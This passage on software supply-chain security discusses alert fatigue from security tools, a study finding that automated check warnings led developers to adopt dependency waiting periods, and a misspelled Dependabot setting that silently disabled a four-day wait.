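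People also have limited attention for the warnings that checks produce. Staff at the US government meeting complained that there is an incentive to make security tools report as much as possible, because a tool that finds nothing seems useless. A company that buys five such tools may end up with thousands of warnings and nobody to read them. Removing a component's internet access, by comparison, takes some work at the start but produces few warnings afterwards.

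A safeguard can provide useful protection even when developers adopt it only to satisfy a check. Tanaka and colleagues found that warnings from automated checking tools had prompted 43 of the 75 decisions to adopt a waiting period for security reasons alone. The developers may only have wanted to clear the warning.

One other project in the study had misspelled the setting's name, so Dependabot ignored the four-day wait that the configuration file appeared to include. An auditor who looked only for the setting could easily have approved the file. Checking whether Dependabot held back a new release would have revealed the mistake.
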